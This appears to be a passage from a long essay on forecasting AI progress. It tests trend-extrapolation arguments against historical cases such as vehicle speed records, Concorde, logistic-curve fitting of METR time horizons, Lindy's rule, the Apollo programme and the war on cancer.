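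In *STINE*, a post to a futurists' mailing list, Broderick (1997) considered the energy needed just to approach *c*. By Einstein's formula, bringing a 100-tonne ship to 99.99% of the speed of light requires about 6 × 10^23 joules, or 150 million megatons of TNT (Broderick's figure of 220 million is somewhat too high). At its present rate, the world would take roughly a thousand years to use that much energy. Stine also had a curve for energy, on which one person would control the output of the Sun by 1981. Broderick (1996) told the same list that when he asked Stine about such forecasts in the 1990s, Stine did not back down and answered that science fiction was still too conservative.

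Broderick thought Stine went wrong by joining up "quite disparate historical trajectories", such as those of horses, trains and rockets. This is only part of the explanation, since the joined-up curve had worked for Sputnik. Stine also expected the number of circuits in computers to keep rising steeply. He was too optimistic about the dates, but Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, credits him with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power. That growth also spanned different technologies, from vacuum tubes to microchips, and it continued for decades after the speed record stalled. A forecaster in 1961 could not have told from the shape of the two curves which one was about to stop.

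### How people apply the comparison to AI

Stine's forecast has come up in online debates about AI. One commenter, who expected AI's remaining weaknesses to disappear within a decade, cited it as a case in which similar reasoning had failed. More often, people cite the speed of light itself as a warning against extending trends. They point out that a driver who extrapolates from the car's acceleration will conclude that it is going to exceed the speed of light.

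In spring 2026, for example, forecasters argued about the revenue of the AI company Anthropic, which had grown 300-fold in three years to an annual rate of $30 billion. A sceptic calculated that another six years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy. Others replied that a few trillion dollars, which would take only about a hundredfold growth, would already be strong evidence of AGI. The sceptic's calculation is a good argument against endless growth, but it has little bearing on whether revenue will grow another hundredfold. To predict that, both sides need to explain what is causing the growth and what might stop it.

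Some people go further and suggest that intelligence itself has a maximum, perhaps not far above the cleverest humans. Some tasks do have a maximum. Nobody can do better at noughts and crosses than a player who never loses, and in 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a maximum rate for carrying data reliably. But a task's maximum need not be close to human performance. Chess also has perfect play, and programs kept improving for many years after one beat the world champion in 1997.

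### What a ceiling on AI would require

Physicists could treat *c* as a limit because they had a precisely defined quantity, a theory that experiments had tested, and a numerical value for the limit. A claim that AI has a similar ceiling would need all three.

Even speed has to be defined carefully. Pions are particles that decay quickly. At rest, half of them decay within 18 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about 5 metres. Yet Gianfelice-Wendt notes that in a beam moving at 99% of *c*, half the pions are still there after 37 metres, because time passes about seven times more slowly for them. Dividing the 37 metres by the 18 nanoseconds that pass for the pions gives a "speed" of about 7*c*. That ratio has no upper limit, so in principle travellers could cross the galaxy within their own lifetimes. Relativity limits speed only when the same observer measures both the distance and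 the time.

The common measures of AI progress are much less well defined than speed. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence as an agent's average score over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. This measure has a maximum, but the weights depend on the length of the shortest program that produces each environment. No general method can compute that length, so no one can work out how far a real system is from the maximum.

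The best candidates for a tested theory are the laws of physics that apply to all computers, such as the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. These laws limit computation, but a forecaster would still need a theory of how much capability a given amount of computation can produce. For that, developers have only curves fitted to past results. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted one to the error that language models make when predicting text, and estimated that the error could never fall below 1.69 on their scale, however large the model. Their best model was at about 1.94. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the curve and got a floor of 1.82. The floor resembles a physical limit, but it comes from extending a trend and changes when someone fits the trend differently. It also applies only to predicting text of the kind in the data, and AI systems can learn in other ways.

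### Near and distant limits

A well-established limit matters to a forecast only if progress could reach it within the forecast period. Heat engines already work close to their limit. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub> of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a gas-fired power station that burns fuel at about 1,600 °C, this is roughly 84%, and the best stations achieve more than 60%. The headroom is a factor of about 1.3, so a forecast that efficiency will double must be wrong. For crewed vehicles in 1982, the headroom below *c* was a factor of 27,000, so the limit did not help predict the next few decades.

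If performance grows exponentially, the time left before it reaches a limit is

$$t = t_d \log_2 R$$

where *t<sub>d</sub>* is the doubling time and *R* is the headroom. A headroom of a million is only 20 doublings. At one doubling every eight years, progress could continue for 160 years, but at one a year it would reach the limit in 20. A distant limit can therefore matter fairly soon in a fast-moving field. The formula also makes forecasts less sensitive to errors in the limit, since getting it wrong by a factor of ten changes the answer by only 3.3 doublings.

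A quantity can also have a limit while a more useful one keeps growing. Physicists build accelerators to produce high-energy collisions, and collision energy has kept rising by large factors while the particles' speed has barely changed. Similarly, a limit on a benchmark score or on operations per joule would not by itself limit what AI systems can do.

Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed was physically impossible, but the trend failed long before the speed of light could limit it. Crewed vehicles stopped getting faster at less than 0.004% of *c*, for reasons unrelated to relativity. People who cite his forecast as an example of a trend stopped by the speed of light are therefore slightly wrong.

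## The airspeed record and S-shaped growth

The official airspeed record has stood since 28 July 1976, when Eldon Joersz and George Morgan of the US Air Force flew a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird at 3,530 kilometres per hour (2,193 miles per hour) over California. Like the other vehicles on Stine's graph, aircraft stopped getting faster far below any physical limit. Engineers knew how to go faster, but too few customers wanted to pay for the extra speed.

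### How the record rose and stopped

The first official record dates from 1906, when Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at 41 km/h in Paris. By April 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt had reached 755 km/h. Piston-engined aircraft were by then close to their limit, and thirty years later the fastest of them beat the Messerschmitt by only 3%. Jets had meanwhile taken over the record. A British Gloster Meteor reached 976 km/h in November 1945, and Lockheed's YF-12, a close relative of the Blackbird, reached 3,331 km/h in May 1965. Between those two flights, the record grew at a rate of one doubling every 11 years. At the same pace, aircraft would have been fast enough to orbit the Earth by about 1999. Instead the record rose by another 6% in 1976 and has not been broken since.

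In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post about AI forecasts, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes the record as a chain of three or four technologies ending with the ramjet, which he says reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. The speed is right, but the Blackbird had turbojets. A turbojet uses a compressor to squeeze the incoming air, while a ramjet has none and relies on the aircraft's own speed. At the Blackbird's top speed, part of the air bypassed the core of each engine, which then worked partly like a ramjet. Ramjets can also go faster than 3,500 km/h. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed test vehicle, flew at Mach 4.3 on one in the 1950s.

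Heat limited the Blackbird. Air that comes to rest in an engine intake warms up according to

$$T = T_{\text{air}}\,(1 + 0.2M^2)$$

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. The air at cruising altitude is at about −56 °C. For an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85, the formula gives −25 °C in the intake. At Mach 2 it gives 117 °C, which aluminium can stand, and at Mach 3.3 it gives 415 °C. The Blackbird's pilots had to keep the air entering the compressor below 427 °C, and Lockheed built most of the airframe from titanium. The formula has no wall in it, but each step up in speed requires more expensive materials.

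William Knight had already flown more than twice as fast as the Blackbird in October 1967, when he took the X-15, a rocket plane, to 7,274 km/h. The X-15 does not hold the official record because a bomber carried it up and dropped it, as another bomber had done with the X-1.

### Why customers stopped paying for speed

The Blackbird was a spy plane, and satellites could photograph the same places without risking a crew. Air forces also spent money on goals other than top speed, such as making aircraft hard to detect. The F-35 fighter, which entered service in 2015, can reach Mach 1.6, which is slower than the Mach 2 the F-104 could reach in 1958.

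Airlines had the chance to fly faster with Concorde, which Britain and France developed together and which carried about 100 passengers at Mach 2. It entered service in January 1976, six months before the Blackbird's record, and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. But flying at Mach 2 is inefficient. Concorde's tanks held almost a tonne of fuel for every seat, and its wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, months before the oil crisis raised the price of fuel.

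Concorde's shock waves also reached the ground as a loud double bang. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Concorde did not have the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. Only British Airways and Air France ever flew it regularly, with seven aircraft each. British Airways made operating profits on it for years, but taxpayers had paid the development cost of more than £1 billion. Both airlines retired it in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and a fall in demand for air travel. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Soviet one, the Tu-144, carried passengers for only seven months.

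Some of these obstacles are now weakening. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic demonstrator, the XB-1, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to replace the ban, which was a legal rather than a physical barrier, with a noise limit. NASA's X-59, which is shaped to soften the bang to a thump, first flew that October. In December Boom began selling gas turbines to AI data centres, partly to pay for its planned airliner. That airliner would cruise at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde, so even a successful revival would leave the record unchanged.

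If AI follows the same path, progress could stop well below what physics permits because the next step costs more than it is worth to buyers. There is little sign of this yet. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls AI perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history, although he is sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts. Unlike a faster airliner, a better AI model can also help engineers design the next one. According to a METR assessment that Williams cites, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up.

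### The logistic curve

Forecasters call growth of this kind an S-curve, or sigmoid: it starts nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, which comes from the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

Here *y* is the quantity that grows, *r* is its initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. While *y* is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, which is its inflection point, and then bends towards *K*. If *E* is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached by the same date, the solution is

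$$y = \frac{E}{1 + E/K}$$

| Pure exponential, *E* | Logistic with ceiling 100 | Logistic with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| 50 | 33 | 48 |
| 500 | 83 | 333 |

In the first row the two logistic curves differ by less than 5%. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 10% therefore cannot tell a ceiling of 100 from a ceiling of 1,000, or from no ceiling at all. The difference is obvious in the second row, but only after another 3.3 doublings. In practice the task is harder, because the forecaster must also estimate *r* from the same data and can mistake a slightly lower growth rate for a low ceiling.

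In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis tested how accurately the ceiling of a logistic curve can be estimated from partial data. They generated artificial data from logistic curves, added random errors, and fitted new curves tens of thousands of times. Modis's rule of thumb from this work is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to about 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within about 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. With less of the curve, the errors grow quickly. The rule also assumes that the process is logistic. A curve fitted to the speeds of piston-engined aircraft in 1939 might have estimated their ceiling almost exactly and still failed to predict that jets would exceed it.

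METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. When all the data come from the left side of the S, small changes in the data can give the fitted curve "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

### Flattening that came late

Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but he objects to people who use this fact to dismiss a forecast without saying when the end will come. He lists three groups who predicted the end too early.

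The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in many countries they kept falling. The second case is solar power. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report from the International Energy Agency, repeatedly projected that annual solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The agency calls its projections scenarios rather than forecasts because they assume particular government policies, but many readers used them as forecasts. Alexander's third case is a paper on METR's time horizons.

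Alexander picked these cases because they were mistakes, so they show that experts can predict the end of a trend too early many times in a row, but not how often this happens. A proper reference class would also include forecasts of flattening that came true, and Stine's opposite error with vehicle speeds. Alexander himself uses the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did flatten. His conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that knowing a ceiling exists doesn't help a forecaster predict when the trend will flatten.

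### The Wharton forecast

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed METR's exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper. The best models at the inflection point had horizons of a little under two hours. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so this curve implies that horizons would level off between three and four hours.

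The logistic curve fitted closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, whereas METR minimised the error in their logarithms, which gives every doubling equal weight. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, which adds 144 to the total squared error. Putting GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of 2 is a tenfold error, but it adds only 0.09. The logistic curve therefore depends mostly on the few models from 2025, and it also has one more adjustable parameter than the exponential.

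Their second model tries to explain the trend. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies: the base model, and "reasoning", which here means training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 introduced this kind of training in September 2024. The formula is

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

where *d* is the release date, *b* and *r* are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and *r* counts as zero for models without reasoning. The constants *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> set the size of each contribution. The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account the trend looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base models were levelling off, much as jets took over from propellers. Its forecast stayed close to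 METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, growth slows as one component after another reaches its ceiling. The product can keep growing only if a new component is added. They leave open whether another advance as large as reasoning is on the way, and say that only knowledge of the field can answer this. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

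### What METR measured afterwards

The paper leaves out a result that METR published on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is above the simple curve's ceiling, but the estimate was very imprecise. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the true value could have been below the ceiling.

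A clearer result came on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 12 in March after finding a mistake in its statistical method, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the bottom of that range is above the simple curve's ceiling. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low.

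The two-part model's forecast held up longer because it did not predict flattening until the summer. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found no flattening. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal, and the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is about ten times the ceiling of the simple logistic curve. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours in late 2025, a year of doubling every 3.6 months gives about 49 hours. METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months gives only 16 hours, which is too low by a factor of about 2.5.

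The second error is less certain than the first because human times in the November suite are mostly estimates, since it is expensive to pay people to spend a week on each test task. This was already a problem in January, when METR (2026) expanded its earlier suite to 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five. If the November figure is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true horizon is about 17 hours, which would fit the old seven-month trend quite well but still be far above four hours.

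ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong. Estimates of the recent pace already differ. METR's January suite gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 109 on the older tasks, while Metavert reports 129 days for models since 2023. Doubling every 89 days multiplies horizons by 17 in a year, compared with 7 for doubling every 129 days.

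Part of the recent speed-up may come from the scale used to measure horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. But in 2023 and 2024 the leading models were moving from 2 to 30 minutes, a range where a small improvement in the models lengthens the horizon a lot. This effect cannot explain the growth in 2026, when horizons were already many hours long.

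A stronger challenge comes from work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The comparison is rough, because Naam's METR-scale figures are conversions from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks and some of the in-house tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even so, AI's ability to do a company's everyday work may be growing along a different curve from its ability to pass automatically scored tests, though nobody has enough data on everyday work to fit that curve.

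AI models have improved somewhat even at designing new tests of AI, although none of the results is useful yet. Faisal reports that METR judged every model "clearly below the bar" at this a year ago, and rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in November.

### The Lindy rule

Alexander says that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For people who think they do not understand AI progress at all, he suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, which is to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. For example, a visitor who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect the next eruption fairly soon. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

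The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version of the argument in 1993. Suppose that the present is a random moment in the life of a trend, so that the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted *t*<sub>0</sub> years will last more than *t* years in total only if that fraction is below *t*<sub>0</sub>/*t*. This has probability

$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t}$$

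where *T* is the total length of the trend. This is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond *t* falls as a power of *t*, and here the power, or exponent, is 1. Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance of reaching 14 years is one half, so the median is seven more years. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about four months to 133 years.

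"On average" is therefore a misleading way to state the rule. With an exponent of 1, the mean is infinite, because very long trends are just common enough to outweigh all the others. For the mean to be seven more years, the exponent has to be 2. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, and the median is less than three more years. Alexander admits that he does not know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

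The answer also depends on which trend the forecaster means. Time horizons began doubling faster around 2024, so that trend was about two and a half years old in May 2026, and the rule gives it a 44% chance of ending within two years. Both figures could be right, since the faster pace could end while the slower one continues.

Many people object that the rule works only for things with no known ceiling. Nobody expects a 90-year-old to live another 90 years, because human lifespans have a well-known limit. AI developers need money, electricity and chips, none of which can grow exponentially for long. If spending on the largest training runs doubled every year, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion now to $128 billion in seven years. Few companies could pay that, even if chips made such a run technically possible.

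Alexander would reply that this is no longer an argument from ignorance. Someone who knows of a ceiling should use it, but must then say how high it is and when the trend will reach it, and address the forecasters who have already tried to model this. Many of them expect developers to keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years. The reply answers people who say only that all exponentials end. It does less to support the 22%, because hardly anyone is as ignorant as the rule assumes, and a forecaster who knows even roughly what the next few years of growth will cost should depart from that figure.

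The airspeed record shows how much that knowledge can improve a forecast. In May 1965, the record had been rising for 59 years, and the rule would have given only a 16% chance that the last increase would come within 11 years. An engineer who knew what happens to metal at Mach 4 and had asked the airlines what they would pay could have given a much higher probability.

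## The moon landing

Supersonic airliners had too few customers, but the moon landing needed only the US government, which decided in 1961 to pay for it. On 25 May that year, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969 and returned to Earth four days later.

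*The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) quotes two commentators who took the moon landing as evidence that "anything man can think of he can do". People who cite Apollo in arguments about AI often make a similar inference. Logsdon, a political scientist, thought the commentators were wrong, and his reasons depend on what engineers already knew when Kennedy decided to attempt a landing.

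### What engineers knew in 1961

On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson answered within three weeks. NASA's planners had been studying a lunar landing since 1959, and in February 1961 a group under George Low had concluded that one was feasible by 1967. According to Logsdon, engineers could complete the project by extending what they were already developing or studying, without any technological breakthroughs.

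The physics was much older. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation,

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where Δ*v* is the speed a rocket can gain, *v<sub>e</sub>* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are its masses before and after it burns its propellant. Leaving for the Moon takes about 12.5 km/s: 7.8 to orbit the Earth, about 1.5 to make up for gravity and air resistance on the way up, and 3.2 to depart from orbit. Hydrogen burned with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of up to about 4.4 km/s. The mass ratio *m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> therefore has to be *e*<sup>12.5/4.4</sup>, or about 17.

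That leaves 5.8% of the take-off mass for everything except propellant. If the engines and empty tanks make up 10%, a single-stage rocket cannot reach the required speed, even with nobody on board. But a rocket can drop its empty tanks on the way. Suppose it has three stages, each of which adds a third of the speed and weighs a tenth as much empty as full. Each burn then needs a mass ratio of only 2.6, and 32% of the mass at the start of the burn remains after the empty stage is dropped. After three stages, 0.32³, or 3.3%, of the take-off mass is on its way to the Moon. The Saturn V sent about 1.5%, partly because its first stage burned kerosene, which produces a slower exhaust.

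Each extra 3 km/s doubles the take-off mass, so high speeds require a large but finite mass. Some scientists had missed this. In 1926 the chemist Alexander Bickerton argued that a moon shot was impossible because a gram of nitroglycerine contains only a tenth of the energy needed to lift a gram of anything out of the Earth's gravity. His figures were about right, but he wrongly assumed that the fuel had to make the trip too, when a rocket leaves nearly all of it behind.

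Other parts of the problem had already been shown to be possible. Gagarin had orbited the Earth and survived, and a Soviet probe had hit the Moon in 1959. Von Braun, who led the development of NASA's large rockets, told Johnson that a landing would take rockets ten times as powerful as the ones the Soviets had, so neither side had much of a head start. The goal also had a yes-or-no test, since everyone would know whether two astronauts had come back.

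In 1961, engineers had not settled how to land on the moon. Only in July 1962 did NASA choose its method, in which a small lander separates from the main craft in lunar orbit and later docks with it. Nobody docked two spacecraft until 1966. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012) claims that NASA didn't really know whether it could meet Kennedy's deadline. This is compatible with Logsdon's account. Engineers in 1961 had good grounds for thinking that a landing was possible, but weaker grounds for thinking it could be done by the deadline.

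### What it cost, and how unusual that was

Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, estimates that the programme cost $25.8 billion, unadjusted for inflation. At its height in the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget, and Apollo employed about 400,000 people and involved some 20,000 companies, universities and government agencies.

The landing came about two years later than Low's group had thought feasible, but within Kennedy's deadline. Whether the program stayed within budget depends on which estimate is used. President Eisenhower's science advisers had expected it to cost $34 billion to $46 billion, which helped persuade him to turn it down. NASA's 1961 estimate was about $20 billion.

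Few large projects do as well. Flyvbjerg has compiled a database of more than 16,000 projects, from dams and motorways to software and Olympic Games. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half came in on budget. About 8.5% were on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, such as a railway's predicted passenger numbers. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) specifies that projects were judged against the initial estimate.

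Under these strict definitions, a railway that opens a week late fails just as one that opens ten years late does, so the 8.5% doesn't show how large the typical miss is. The figures show that meeting one target is poor evidence of meeting the others, since fewer than one in five of the projects that met their budget also met their schedule. For AI, they are a reason to expect announced dates to slip and costs to overrun. They don't show whether AGI is possible, because they come from projects such as dams and motorways, which hardly anyone doubts can be built.

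The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. By then 24 people had flown there and 12 had walked on it. Nobody went back for more than fifty years, although the physics had not changed and the engineering had improved. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon and back (Drake, 2026, *NASA’s Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*). The next mission, in 2027, is to practise docking in Earth orbit, and as of June NASA was planning a landing for 2028 (Dinner, 2026, *NASA reveals Artemis 3 astronaut crew*).

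The main difference between Apollo and the new programme, Artemis, is money. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that the United States spent about $290 billion in 2025 dollars to reach the first Apollo landing and will have spent about $105 billion by the first Artemis landing. The government stopped paying for moon landings once it had beaten the Soviet Union, and it lost the capability along with the factories and the people. AI would probably not disappear in the same way. Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it as a file, so existing models would stay in use even if a fall in spending slowed further progress.

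### The war on cancer

In December 1969, five months after the landing, full-page newspaper advertisements addressed to President Richard Nixon read "You can cure cancer", with 1976, the country's 200th birthday, as a suggested date for the cure. The campaigner Mary Lasker paid for them, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. In January 1971, Nixon called for a cancer effort of the kind that "split the atom and took man to the moon". He asked for an extra $100 million to start with, according to *President Richard Nixon*, a National Cancer Institute page. That December he signed the National Cancer Act and said Congress was committed to providing whatever funds were necessary.

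Many leading scientists opposed the plan because they feared it would draw attention away from other research, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*. In a 1975 broadcast replayed by Retro Report, NBC News found "little tangible to show" for the money.

The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States was about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971. It rose to 215 in 1991 and then fell to about 142 by 2022, 29% below the 1971 rate. Much of the fall came from people giving up smoking. The share of patients alive five years after diagnosis rose from about half in the mid-1970s to about 70%, but this exaggerates the progress. If screening finds a tumour three years earlier but the patient still dies on the same day, measured survival increases by three years.

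Doctors now cure most cases of childhood leukaemia and of testicular cancer that has spread, both of which were usually fatal in the 1960s. But researchers had discovered that "cancer" is many diseases with different causes, and a treatment for one often did nothing for another. Lack of money does not obviously explain why other cancers remained hard to cure, since the National Cancer Institute had spent about $105 billion by 2009, although over nearly four decades.

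The optimism persisted despite all this. In 2015 Gary Gilliland, president of a leading cancer centre in Seattle, thought cures for most if not all cancers were plausible within ten years, according to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016). Cancer still killed about 600,000 Americans in 2025.

Nixon used the comparison again in November 1973, after Arab states cut off oil exports to the United States. He invoked Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, and promised that the country would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. In 1980 it imported more oil than it had in 1973. It became a net exporter of energy in 2019, mainly because companies had learned to extract oil and gas from shale. No physical limit ruled out this goal, but the country reached it 39 years later than promised.

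### Which problems yield to technology

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. Money and political will are part of the answer, but he came to think that some kinds of know-how are also much harder to improve than others. Nelson argues in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002) that progress is fastest where people can run well-defined experiments, get clear results quickly and repeat in one place what worked in another.

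An aircraft designer can test a wing in a wind tunnel and expect it to behave much the same in flight. A new way of teaching children to read may take years to evaluate, and it often succeeds in one school but fails in the next because nobody can specify exactly what made it work. Theory isn't always necessary. Sailors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, and they could use the discovery because drinking it is hard to get wrong.

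In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, published three rules in the journal *Nature* for recognising problems that technology can solve. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them. The technology itself must account for most of the causal link between the problem and its solution. People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Research should be improving an existing, standardised technical core. Vaccines meet all three conditions, whereas teaching children to read meets none. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, anyone can count the cases it prevents, and researchers have been refining the same basic method for two centuries.

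Apollo fits the rules well. Cancer research in 1971 had a clear measure of success, the death rate, but it had no treatment that acted on the causes of most cancers and no common core to improve.

A narrow AI target such as proving theorems also fits. A valid proof is itself the solution, and it stays valid even if the person who receives it is badly trained. If a system writes the proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, although mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Theorem proving also has a standard core, which is a large language model that developers train further by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some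 solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

AGI meets the rules less clearly. Under the definition Sarma and colleagues use, AGI is a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Good work means different things for a surgeon, a negotiator and a primary school teacher, and much of it depends on colleagues and local habits, which a model trained elsewhere does not contain. But a good teacher's skill is hard to pass on, whereas an AI system that acquired it could be copied to every school. If developers can get such skills into a model, AI might succeed in fields where earlier technologies failed.

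The requirement for uncontroversial criteria is the hardest for AGI to meet. Experts disagree about how to define AGI, and the results of much valuable work, such as a business strategy or a research programme, take years to judge. Both problems also slow development, because the training method that worked so well for mathematics needs a quick and reliable check. AGI has a standardised core, the same one that theorem provers use, but the main dispute is whether improving it will be enough.

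A goal that fails the rules can still be achieved. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz point out in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that Alessandro Volta invented the battery with no science to guide him and no existing core to improve. They conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Sarewitz and Nelson expected programmes that break the rules to succeed only in the long run, with a significant chance of failure.

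If AGI resembles cancer more than Apollo, it may not arrive on a single date. The term would cover many separate problems, as "cancer" covers many diseases. AI would become able to do some kinds of work early, just as chemotherapy became able to cure advanced testicular cancer early, while other kinds would take decades longer.

### Climbing trees to reach the Moon

Critics of AI have used the Moon for the opposite purpose. In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised researchers who defined progress as any movement towards the final goal. By that definition, he objected, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon. In a later version, in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007), the climber is a monkey. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating early success as evidence that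 more of the same will reach the final goal.

Dreyfus was largely right about his original target, the 1960s effort to build intelligence out of explicit rules and symbols, which stalled on everyday common sense. He did less well when he named particular things that computers would not do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 ping-pong matches against human players.

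Critics have since applied the argument to language models. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quoted the monkey comparison in response to people who had called OpenAI's GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in 2023 that large language models are an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He thinks that a system needs to learn how the physical world works and how to plan in it, and that predicting text doesn't teach either. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company based on this view.

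The comparison is hard to test because a climber who measures only height sees steady progress all the way up. A tall tree's height is about one ten-millionth of the distance to the Moon. A small rocket doesn't get much closer, but the same equation describes small and large rockets, so an engineer can calculate how much bigger it needs to be. No such equation relates today's AI models to AGI, so a forecaster has to look for less direct signs.

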